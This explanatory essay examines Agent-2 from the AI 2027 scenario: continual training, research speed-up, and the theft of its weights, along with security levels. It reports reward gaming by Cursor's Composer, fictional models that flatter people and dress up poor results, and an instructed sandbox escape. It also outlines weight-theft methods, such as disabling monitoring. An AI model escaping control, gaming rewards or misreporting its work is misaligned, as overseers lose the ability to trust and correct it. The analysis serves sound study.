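# Agent-2 in AI 2027: the continually trained model and the theft of its weights

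## AI 2027 and its fictional model Agent-2

*AI 2027* is a scenario, part forecast and part fiction, about how artificial intelligence could overtake human abilities within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it online on 3 April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI model named Agent-2 working by January 2027 and keeps it secret. Chinese operatives steal a copy of its weights the following month.

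The scenario has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo used to do research at OpenAI. Eli Lifland leads the all-time rankings of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen had worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the others' material to make it readable. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that they wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people.

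Readers kept misunderstanding the year in the title of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, so the team added a note to the web version in November 2025. The year was their mode, the single most likely year for human-level AI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later, because AI could arrive only a little sooner than expected but could also arrive decades later, and that long tail pushes the median back without moving the peak. Alexander had been franker at publication, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blog post that announced the project, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would be annoying, and that readers might think of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defended the scenario's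 precision, arguing that a vague story is more likely to be true but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to work with.

Agent-2 appears just after the end of 2026. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to that point as much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. For 2027, it gives a wide margin of error, in which events might plausibly run five times slower or faster than written.

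OpenBrain stands in for whichever American company leads the field, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. DeepCent is the leading Chinese company. OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 is Agent-0. The company builds Agent-1 to speed up its own research and releases it to the public in early 2026. Agent-2 follows in January 2027, and Agent-3, a better programmer than any human, in March. By October, newspapers have a leaked memo warning that Agent-4 is working against its makers.

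All of these models are neural networks. A network stores what it learns in training as numbers called weights, and Agent-2's weights fill a file of about three terabytes. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment of training. Training has two stages. The network first learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it skills and behaviour, for instance by setting it tasks and reinforcing whatever worked. In January 2027, OpenBrain is post-training Agent-2 with no planned end, producing new weights every day.

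### What Agent-2 can do

OpenBrain wants Agent-2 for AI research, which AI 2027 divides into research engineering and "research taste". Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best humans at research engineering, which means designing and carrying out experiments. Research taste means knowing which experiments are worth doing, and Agent-2 ranks at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists in this skill. The humans therefore keep their jobs, each managing a team of AIs.

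AI 2027 predicted that research taste would lag because feedback takes longer to arrive and there is less data to learn from. It may not be lagging much. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste. But those tasks had verifiable answers, and much of what scientists mean by taste concerns questions whose answers nobody can check for a year.

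Agent-2 also has more alarming abilities. It is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and together they can find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The company's safety team also concludes that if Agent-2 escaped and aimed to survive, it might be able to do so by breaking into servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection. Nobody in the story knows how well it would do after a few weeks. The tests measure only what the model is able to do, not whether it would ever try.

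### The research progress multiplier

The plot of AI 2027 depends on its "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. Early in 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so a week of work with Agent-1 yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. Later versions of Agent-1 raise the multiplier to 2, and Agent-2 raises it to 3.

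The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so a multiplier of 3 is a much stronger claim than programmers writing code three times faster. It measures speed relative to human researchers working on their own. If they would halve the cost of training a given model every year, a multiplier of 3 would halve it every four months. Progress would still reach the same limits, only sooner. In AI 2027's example, a multiplier of 100 would halve the cost every 3.65 days, perhaps five to ten times in all, before reaching the limits that human researchers would have reached in five to ten years.

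AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, and an AI that writes good code does not speed up the construction of power stations or chip factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that each source has historically contributed about half of the progress. In the story, Agent-2 triples the rate of algorithmic progress. If growth in computing power stays the same, overall progress runs at (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 times the normal rate. The same calculation gives 1.5 for late Agent-1 and 2.5 for Agent-3, whose algorithmic multiplier is 4. Kokotajlo and colleagues round the Agent-3 figure down to "roughly 2x".

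The result depends on how progress is split between algorithms and computing power. If algorithms supplied 70% of progress, tripling their contribution would give 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. There is now some reason to think that their share is above half. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications), 200 times the scenario's figure for GPT-4. But in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than a fortieth of Agent-1's total. These included some models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026) explained that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

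The comparison covers only one company and "most" of its released models, and the size of a single training run is a poor guide to how much hardware a company owns. When the AI Futures Project checked its predictions in early 2026, it found that computing power was growing mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest single training run. Still, the cost of training is probably not a good reason to expect Agent-2 to be late.

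### Why OpenBrain keeps the model to itself

OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2 to the public yet, saying the model is dangerous. AI 2027 puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks and gives two other motives. The company would rather use the model for its own research, and Agent-2 is still improving so much with further post-training that there is little reason to stop and turn it into a product. AI 2027 also notes that a gap of a few months between internal results and release is common anyway, since testing takes time.

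Only about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do. Of these, 200 work for the company: 140 are on the teams that make models more capable, 25 work in security and monitoring, 15 assess dangerous capabilities, 10 are executives, and 10, or one in twenty, work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to want what its makers intend. The other 50 are government officials, 15 of them from the White House. Several of the 250 are also spies. Meanwhile, the public's understanding of AI falls further behind.

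The closest real parallel to Agent-2 came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to about 40 organisations for defensive security work. *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared the model to Agent-2. The update came from FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had contributed the most cautious estimates to the original project. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious unknown flaws in widely used software. When researchers told it to try to escape a restricted environment, it chained four vulnerabilities together, reached the internet and emailed a researcher.

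FutureSearch nonetheless judged that Mythos "hasn't reached that level", meaning Agent-2's ability to survive and copy itself in the wild. That seems right on this evidence, because breaking out once, on instruction, is much easier than keeping a hidden base running for weeks. Anthropic also published its findings about the model's hacking abilities, whereas OpenBrain shares such findings only with the silo.

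The delays are easier to compare. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, six weeks before announcing it. The company has since released stronger models to the public, the best of which is Fable 5.2. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the charts Kaplan published in December include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that were still unreleased at that point. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2. OpenAI has also disclosed an unreleased model from November. A lag of up to four months is about what AI 2027 envisaged, although in the scenario outsiders would not have seen the charts.

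### How the forecast has held up

The authors have graded their predictions twice. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%.

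The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that AI's speed-up of research had, by the authors' own estimate, reached only 17% of what they had predicted. This is a serious objection, because the speed-up is what makes Agent-2 matter. The authors explained that they had since reduced their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the whole curve started from a lower point. One of them also replied to the blog that the leading companies' revenue had by then overtaken the forecast.

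In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also gave new forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

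| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

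The speed-up of AI research, which had lagged behind the other predictions, then moved ahead of schedule. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress due to AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier calculation, which attributes half of progress to algorithms, gives a lower result. For total progress to run at 1.7 times the normal rate, the multiplier on algorithms must be 2.4, which lies between late Agent-1 and Agent-2. Depending on the calculation,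 Anthropic had either come close to the multiplier that defines Agent-2 or passed it before Agent-2 was due in the story.

The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In August, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the estimate by November.

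They changed their minds anyway, and all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. This is a higher bar than the automated coder, because a company would rather have these AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The new forecast makes the later medians in the table out of date. They wrote the update in a hurry, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and named the METR report as the biggest single reason for the change.

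## How Agent-2 keeps training without finishing

A company normally trains a language model for months, stops, tests the result and releases it under a version number. OpenBrain instead keeps training Agent-2 in a daily cycle of post-training, in which the model produces much of the material it then learns from.

### The daily loop

Each day, copies of the current Agent-2 work through video games, coding problems and pieces of AI research. They also write synthetic data, training material produced by a model instead of a person. OpenBrain scores and filters all this output. The PDF edition of AI 2027 gives rejection sampling as an example of filtering. The model answers the same question many times, and the company keeps only the answers that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly. DeepSeek and Meta had already used this method with real models.

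The surviving examples go into training. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which each attempt receives a numerical reward and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenBrain then sends the new weights to the servers, which also gives thieves a chance to steal them, and the new version produces the next day's attempts. If Agent-2 gets slightly better at debugging on Monday, Tuesday's data contain slightly better debugging. By March 2027, three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies generate data day and night, while another two update the weights. If the sites are of similar size, OpenBrain uses more computing power to produce examples than to train on them.

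Some of the training data comes from people whom OpenBrain pays to record themselves solving long tasks. The calculation assumes 20,000 full-time workers, each working 2,000 hours a year at $100 an hour, for a total of $4 billion a year, or a tenth of OpenBrain's computing bill for 2026. The recordings are probably useful because the internet has plenty of finished programs and papers but few records of the false starts that led to them.

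### What changes from Agent-1 to Agent-3

Even Agent-1 never quite finishes training. OpenBrain often updates it with more data or retrains part of it to fix a weakness. For instance, if Agent-1 handles Python much better than some obscure programming language, the company generates training data in the obscure one. It also develops a curriculum to teach the model to use Slack, the office messaging service. OpenBrain makes each of these updates for a particular purpose, but it updates Agent-2 continually.

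Agent-3 stores its memories as vectors, whereas older AI agents kept notes in ordinary text. Vectors are long lists of numbers that hold more information than text, but people can't easily read them. Some of these memory banks last for a single task, while others serve every agent in a company or profession.

Agent-3 also depends on iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification gives a model, M0, far more computing power than usual for each problem, by letting it think for longer or by running many copies and choosing the best answer. Distillation then trains a new model, M1, to reach the same answers quickly and with less computing power. Since M1 without amplification is better than M0 was, amplifying M1 should produce even better answers, and the process repeats. AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go this way, with a search through possible moves as the amplification.

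Agent-2's filtered data are already a crude version of this. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that early forms of the method had worked for years on maths and coding problems with clear answers. In its scenario, the change in 2027 is that models have become good enough to judge work without a clear answer. By June, OpenBrain has chosen nearly continuous reinforcement learning over giant new training runs.

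### Three meanings of "continual learning"

AI 2027 describes Agent-2 as effectively "online learning". The more common term is continual learning, which people use in at least three senses.

A company can retrain one shared model very often, so that all its users get the same new version. Or a model can learn on the job, as a new employee does, with one person's correction changing how it behaves from then on. Critics usually find this on-the-job learning missing. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* (2026) argues that the lesson from a user's correction rarely carries beyond that one incident, so a system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. Finally, a product can leave the weights unchanged, keep notes outside the model, and feed them back in when they seem relevant.

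Agent-2 is a shared model whose weights are updated once a day using data that the previous version generated. AI 2027 doesn't describe individual copies learning from their own work between updates. If a copy runs a bad experiment on Monday, it has learned nothing lasting by that evening. At best, a record of the failure enters the training data and every copy benefits on Tuesday. This is more modest than an AI that learns like a person, and much closer to what engineers already know how to build.

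The ambiguity has caused confusion. When the authors graded their predictions in February 2026, a reader commented that the line about Agent-1 never really "finishing" training deserved a B- to B. The reader took it to mean something like retraining every day or week on new internet data, while real companies still seemed to finish a model and then release it. The AI Futures Project replied that the scenario places continual learning in early 2027, so it was wrong to read the Agent-1 line as predicting it for the end of 2025. The reply is fair because the text about Agent-1 describes only frequent updates, although "frequently" is so vague that any grade is arguable.

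### A real model that changes every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already runs a faster training loop than OpenBrain's. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on users' reactions.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when p is lower. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

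Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. It moved quickly because the mathematics of its training method assumes that the attempts come from the version about to be updated. After an update, the old attempts describe a model that is no longer in use, so the company has to deploy the new one and watch what it does. OpenBrain has the same reason to use fresh data from the day before.

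In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests. It releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. In a trial comparing versions on real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

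So the forecast's daily updates are no longer speculative. But these gains are small, and Composer is a specialised product. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had already done the expensive general training. Cursor also has a huge number of real users to judge the results, whereas OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house and must invent most of the tasks and grading itself.

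### Gamed rewards and tasks that are hard to check

Composer's training went wrong in two ways. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

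Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this sort of gaming a greater risk but also easier to catch, because real users notice when their work isn't done. In a simulated task, cheating just produces a higher score. By that argument, OpenBrain is in a worse position than Cursor to catch it.

Research is harder to grade than code. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but research taste improves slowly because its feedback takes longer, too long for a daily update. OpenBrain's early training tasks avoid this problem by giving the model instructions for the experiments and grading it as an engineer. Agent-3's tasks are more open, and the instruction to the copies ends with "The more impressive it is, the higher your score." This also rewards work that only looks impressive, and in the story, Agent-3 learns to make poor results look better than they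 are.

Training on a model's own output can also copy its mistakes into the next version and gradually lose unusual but valuable material, unless the data is filtered well. OpenBrain's filters, human recordings and tasks with external scores should all help, but the filters depend on how reliably they can check the data. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is far more complex than any simulator and that a model has to keep learning from the world itself. They may be right about intelligence in general, but their argument applies less to Agent-2's coding tasks, where running the program gives an answer that the model didn't make up.

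### Does a model forget its old skills?

Training a network on something new can damage its existing abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Agent-2 is updated every day, so it would be impossible if every update did this.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, to do maths, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers from elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts and is rewarded only for success. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while barely changing the benchmark scores. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar results on the new tasks but substantially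 lowered the benchmark scores, most of all when the new task was maths.

They explain forgetting by how far training moves the model, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the old model gives each possible answer a probability p and the new one gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the answers. If the old model is split 50–50 between two answers, a shift to 60–40 gives a divergence of about 0.02, while a shift to 99–1 gives about 1.6. The divergence on the new task alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning tends to move the model less because it starts from answers the model already gives. When the researchers chose supervised examples to keep the move small, the image model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

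*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that Llama and Qwen models forget less with reinforcement learning. This suggests that Agent-2 might forget less too, since its training relies on reinforcement learning.

The advantage may be smaller than it seemed. In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach showed in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting came from aggressive training settings. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools by supervised fine-tuning, once with the settings that gave the best score on the new task and once with smaller steps and smaller batches. The gentler version scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on the old skills. For the case where Chen and colleagues had found the worst forgetting, Joshi and colleagues found settings that matched reinforcement learning on the new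 task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

Either way, the results are encouraging for Agent-2, since a company can limit forgetting if it measures old skills as well as new ones. But these experiments taught small models one or two new tasks, while OpenBrain updates a giant one every day. Losing just 0.1% of an old skill per update, too little to notice on most tests, would compound to a loss of about 31% over a year. OpenBrain's suite of tasks keeps expanding, so it can presumably keep training Agent-2 on the old ones, but skills that nobody thought to include would still be at risk.

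### What the leading labs do in late 2026

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained early in 2026 that a leading model's weights are frozen once it is deployed, so telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them. If the weights weren't frozen, malicious users could train a shared model to be racist, and even well-meaning users might eventually make it forget its original training. Lawfare also reported that researchers hadn't yet made continual learning robust enough for the leading models.

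Companies were still releasing named versions in the autumn, but more frequently. According to Last Week in AI (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol in September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, while Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 within days of each other. No leading lab appears to have announced that it updates a general model every day. They could be doing so privately, since outsiders would also see a series of named releases if a company took occasional snapshots of a model that never stopped training. But the public evidence for an Agent-2-style loop comes from Cursor, not from the companies that OpenBrain is supposed to resemble.

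### Testing a model that won't stay the same

Safety testing usually assumes that people use the same model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* shows how this assumption can fail, using an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its weights differ from the ones the developers evaluated, even though nobody has released a new version.

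Agent-2 doesn't learn from each user in this way, so OpenBrain could at least test each day's version before using it. Cursor does something similar every five hours. Automatic tests of this kind are good at catching a sudden drop in a known skill, but Cursor discovered Composer's excessive questions by monitoring it in use. Deeper testing takes far longer. In the story, Agent-3's strengths and weaknesses take months to become clear, and two months of daily updates would produce about 60 versions of Agent-2. The safety team's finding that Agent-2 might survive on its own after an escape therefore applies to the version the team tested, and later versions are probably more capable. OpenBrain could freeze one version, examine it thoroughly and use only that, but it would give up the daily improvements that are the purpose of continual training.

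AI 2027 nevertheless describes Agent-2 as "mostly aligned". Agent-2 tends to flatter people and repeat the company's party line, but it isn't working against its makers. AI 2027 stresses that this is a guess, and that researchers have no consensus about what goals such systems would develop. Agent-2 still reasons in text, which gives its supervisors some idea of what it is doing.

The verdict that Agent-2 is mostly aligned has no date, which makes it harder to trust. AI 2027 describes how long training on difficult tasks gradually distorts the helpful and honest character that earlier training gave Agent-3, because success earns more reward than honesty does. Agent-2 goes through the same kind of training every day, so a version that was mostly aligned in January might be less so by March. OpenBrain still relies on Agent-2 from April 2027 to help monitor Agent-3, which produces far more text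 than people could check.

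## How the weights are stolen and whether they could be

To steal Agent-2, someone has to get a very large file out of a data centre. Whether that is plausible depends on how much effort the thieves can put in and how much OpenBrain can withstand. AI 2027 rates both on a scale from RAND, an American research institute that studied how to protect model weights and urged companies to start investing in that protection immediately.

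### Attackers and security levels

A company's RAND level is the strongest class of attacker it can withstand. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, summarises the classes as follows.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Team | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | Several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | One person or a group | Several weeks |
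| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | About 10 | Several months |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies on a standard operation | Up to $10 million | About 100 | A year |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | About 1,000 | Several years |

State-backed groups and intelligence agencies run more than 100 level 4 operations every year. The cost would hardly deter them. OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026, which is 4,000 times the budget of a level 4 operation and 40 times that of a level 5 one.

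Dean adapts the scale into weights security levels, or WSL. A company at WSL4 has a 95% chance of stopping a level 4 attacker from taking its best model's weights in under two months. If an agency tried every two months, and each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in a year would still be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶).

Algorithmic secrets, the know-how behind training and running models, have their own scale because they are much harder to protect. A company fails Dean's test if an attacker gets more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of ideas from the past month. A kilobyte is a few paragraphs of text, which an employee can remember. Dean compares this with the 2 terabytes a month that a thief of weights might have to move, and puts the difference at around a million times, though it is actually two billion. AI 2027 therefore assumes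 that Chinese intelligence has been collecting OpenBrain's secrets, and sometimes its code, for years before it tries to take the weights.

### OpenBrain's defences at the end of 2026

Dean placed companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 in December 2024, assuming that about 1,000 of their employees worked with model weights every day. Google might already have been at WSL3. In the story, OpenBrain is at level 2 in early 2026 and level 3 by mid-year, and the forecast puts its WSL at about 3.3 in December. It can probably stop a crime syndicate, but it is well short of the WSL4 needed to stop even a standard state operation.

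According to the AI Futures Project, about 5% of OpenBrain's staff work on security, which would be 150 people in a company of 3,000. They are very good at it, but they mostly can't impose rules that would slow down research. Dean thinks the main difficulty in reaching WSL3 is restricting the fast internet connections that leave the data centres, and researchers who move huge files all day have good reason to object to that.

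Insiders are an even harder problem. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with access to important secrets are leaking them to China, roughly the rate of spies among the top people on the Manhattan Project, and that the share peaks at 1% in 2026. With about 2,000 such employees, the peak is 20 people. Restricting access helps only partly, because a randomly chosen group of 200 employees has an 87% chance of including at least one spy at a rate of 1%, and a 63% chance at 0.5%. OpenBrain doesn't choose its 200 at random, and someone who can leak ideas can't necessarily reach the weights, but Dean also thought it likely that one spy or coerced employee would remain in a group of that size.

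### The theft and its arithmetic

China's hackers think they can steal the weights with help from their spies, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between taking Agent-1 in 2026 and waiting for a better model, which risks letting OpenBrain improve its defences first. They wait, and order the theft in February 2027, shortly after OpenBrain has shown Agent-2 to the US government.

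An insider, who may be a willing spy, coerced or unwitting, provides access to the servers that run Agent-2. The thieves take a checkpoint in about 25 pieces, each from a different server, and send them to China. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer early in the morning and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. By then the weights are gone. Russia also tries to steal them but fails because it started too late and hasn't recruited the right people.

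In the more detailed explanation on the AI Futures Project's website, the thieves either fool the live monitoring or switch it off. This is a little hard to reconcile with Agent-1 raising the alarm. Perhaps Agent-1 is separate from the live monitoring, or perhaps it detects the theft only after the data has left.

The timing is easier to check. Each piece is about 100 gigabytes and leaves at just under 1 gigabyte per second, so sending it takes about 100 seconds. If all 25 pieces left at once, they would use about 25 gigabytes per second, a quarter of the roughly 100 that the whole site can send. If they left one after another, the transfer would take about 42 minutes. Either way, it would finish well within two hours. The pieces add up to 2.5 terabytes, slightly less than the 3 terabytes that the website now gives for the file, but the difference would add only a few minutes.

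The bigger problem is that AI 2027 and Dean's supporting forecast give different sizes for the file. The forecast puts the leading model of the time at 8 to 10 terabytes. At 10 terabytes, sending the 25 pieces would take almost seven minutes if they all left simultaneously, but nearly three hours if they left one after another, which is longer than the whole operation is supposed to last. The theft would still be possible, but it would be slower or more conspicuous.

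The 2025 PDF edition suggests where the mismatch came from. It describes the stolen file as 2.5 terabytes, containing 5 trillion parameters (the individual weights) at half precision. Half precision uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so the file should be 10 terabytes, in line with Dean's forecast. To fit 5 trillion parameters into 2.5 terabytes, OpenBrain would have to store each one in 4 bits. Companies do run models at reduced precision to save memory, so the smaller file is possible, but the PDF specifies half precision. The website now lists the size as about 3 terabytes and no longer gives the number of parameters.

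The explanation of how the thieves get past the encryption also differs between the PDF of AI 2027 and the current website. OpenBrain uses confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted so that even the people running a server shouldn't be able to read it. In the PDF, the insider's administrator rights are enough to get around this protection. On the website, the thieves also need to exploit a weakness in the hardware to obtain the keys. The new version is more convincing, since keeping administrators out is a main purpose of confidential computing, but it also makes the theft more difficult because an insider is no longer enough.

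Academic researchers have published attacks on several chip makers' versions of confidential computing, although some require physical access to the machine. It is much less certain whether such an attack would work against a well-defended data centre in 2027 than whether 3 terabytes could leave it in two hours.

### What security professionals expected

Dean supported the forecast with anonymous polls of people attending workshops on AI security. Of the 27 who answered one question, 21 thought that a state would probably steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030. The sample is small, and people who attend such workshops are likely to be more worried than most. The question also covered thefts as late as the end of 2029, while the theft in AI 2027 happens in February 2027.

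In another poll, ten other respondents put a 46.9% chance on the US government learning of a 2027 theft within a month, though ten answers are too few to support that precision. Dean nevertheless expected the government to find out within a month, and in the story the White House learns of the theft almost immediately.

This difference affects later events too, because OpenBrain's new security measures and the American response both depend on somebody noticing the theft. If the respondents were right, there is about an even chance that China gets Agent-2 and Washington doesn't find out for at least a month. Meanwhile, OpenBrain would have no particular reason to close its connections, and the thieves could come back for a newer checkpoint.

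### Why China steals only one model

Closing every fast connection out of the data centres would be the simplest reliable way to prevent another theft, but the sites that train Agent-2 have to exchange updated weights quickly. OpenBrain therefore keeps the links between them open, with more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption, and shuts down most of its other external connections. The AI Futures Project had already noted that the cables between sites, especially the points where they join, might not be safe from eavesdroppers.

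AI 2027 estimates that by the time OpenBrain has Agent-3, whose weights take up about 10 terabytes, a similar theft would take more than three months. That implies an average speed of at most about 1.3 megabytes per second, compared with the 100 gigabytes per second that a site could send before. The limit slows OpenBrain's research only slightly. It wouldn't guarantee safety against a billion-dollar operation, but US intelligence agencies are confident they would detect one in advance.

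A theft that takes three months is also much less useful to the thief. Agent-3 arrives only two months after Agent-2, so the stolen model may be out of date before the thief has all of it.

Some readers on the forum LessWrong doubted that China would steal weights only once. One called it naive to think that China could take them only once or twice, because it already had spies inside the company and could also learn from the model's outputs. Another, who had commented on a draft of AI 2027, guessed that China would steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, because companies were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning and compression might shrink the files further. The same reader still thought a single theft was plausible, since OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, and that doesn't leave time for many operations that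 take months each.

Dean, posting as romeo, agreed that a second theft was very plausible and said the choice had been a "toss up" when the team wrote the story. The team chose one theft for two main reasons. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another attempt harder and, above all, slower to prepare. China also had less to gain from trying again, because it was only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027.

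The second reason seems stronger than the first, because a speed limit protects a model only as long as its file stays large. At 1.3 megabytes per second, 10 terabytes take three months to transfer, but a 2.5-terabyte version of the same model would take only about three weeks. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing models makes this kind of theft easier. OpenBrain could lower the limit, but a low enough limit would interfere with the company's own work.

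### Security at the real companies

There is little public information about security at the real companies, and much of it is old. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most AI labs at level 2 or 3 and estimated that level 5 could take five years of research and development. Dean expects OpenBrain to get from WSL3 to WSL5 in about 12 months, with the government treating it as a top priority and AI doing much of the work. Both estimates could be right, since the talk didn't assume help from superhuman programmers. If that help arrives late, OpenBrain will reach WSL5 later than Dean expects.

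Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for more dangerous models includes protections against the theft of weights. In May 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard about a week before announcing that its ASL-3 protections were in place. The standard no longer required the company to withstand theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt wasn't so sure, because outsiders don't know how many employees have such access. In AI 2027, an insider with this kind of access lets the thieves in at OpenBrain.

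Some people on LessWrong doubt that a company with a popular product can protect its weights from a state. One commenter argued that copies of the weights must be kept in many internet-connected data centres, and that removing them would cost the company 99% of its income. Another replied that a company could keep an internal research model on protected servers. The first commenter answered that building such servers would stop the company's most advanced training for months, if not years.

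OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-2, but it runs thousands of copies and sends them new weights every day, so it gives up much of the security that secrecy could have provided. Securing the model properly would slow down the research OpenBrain built it for.

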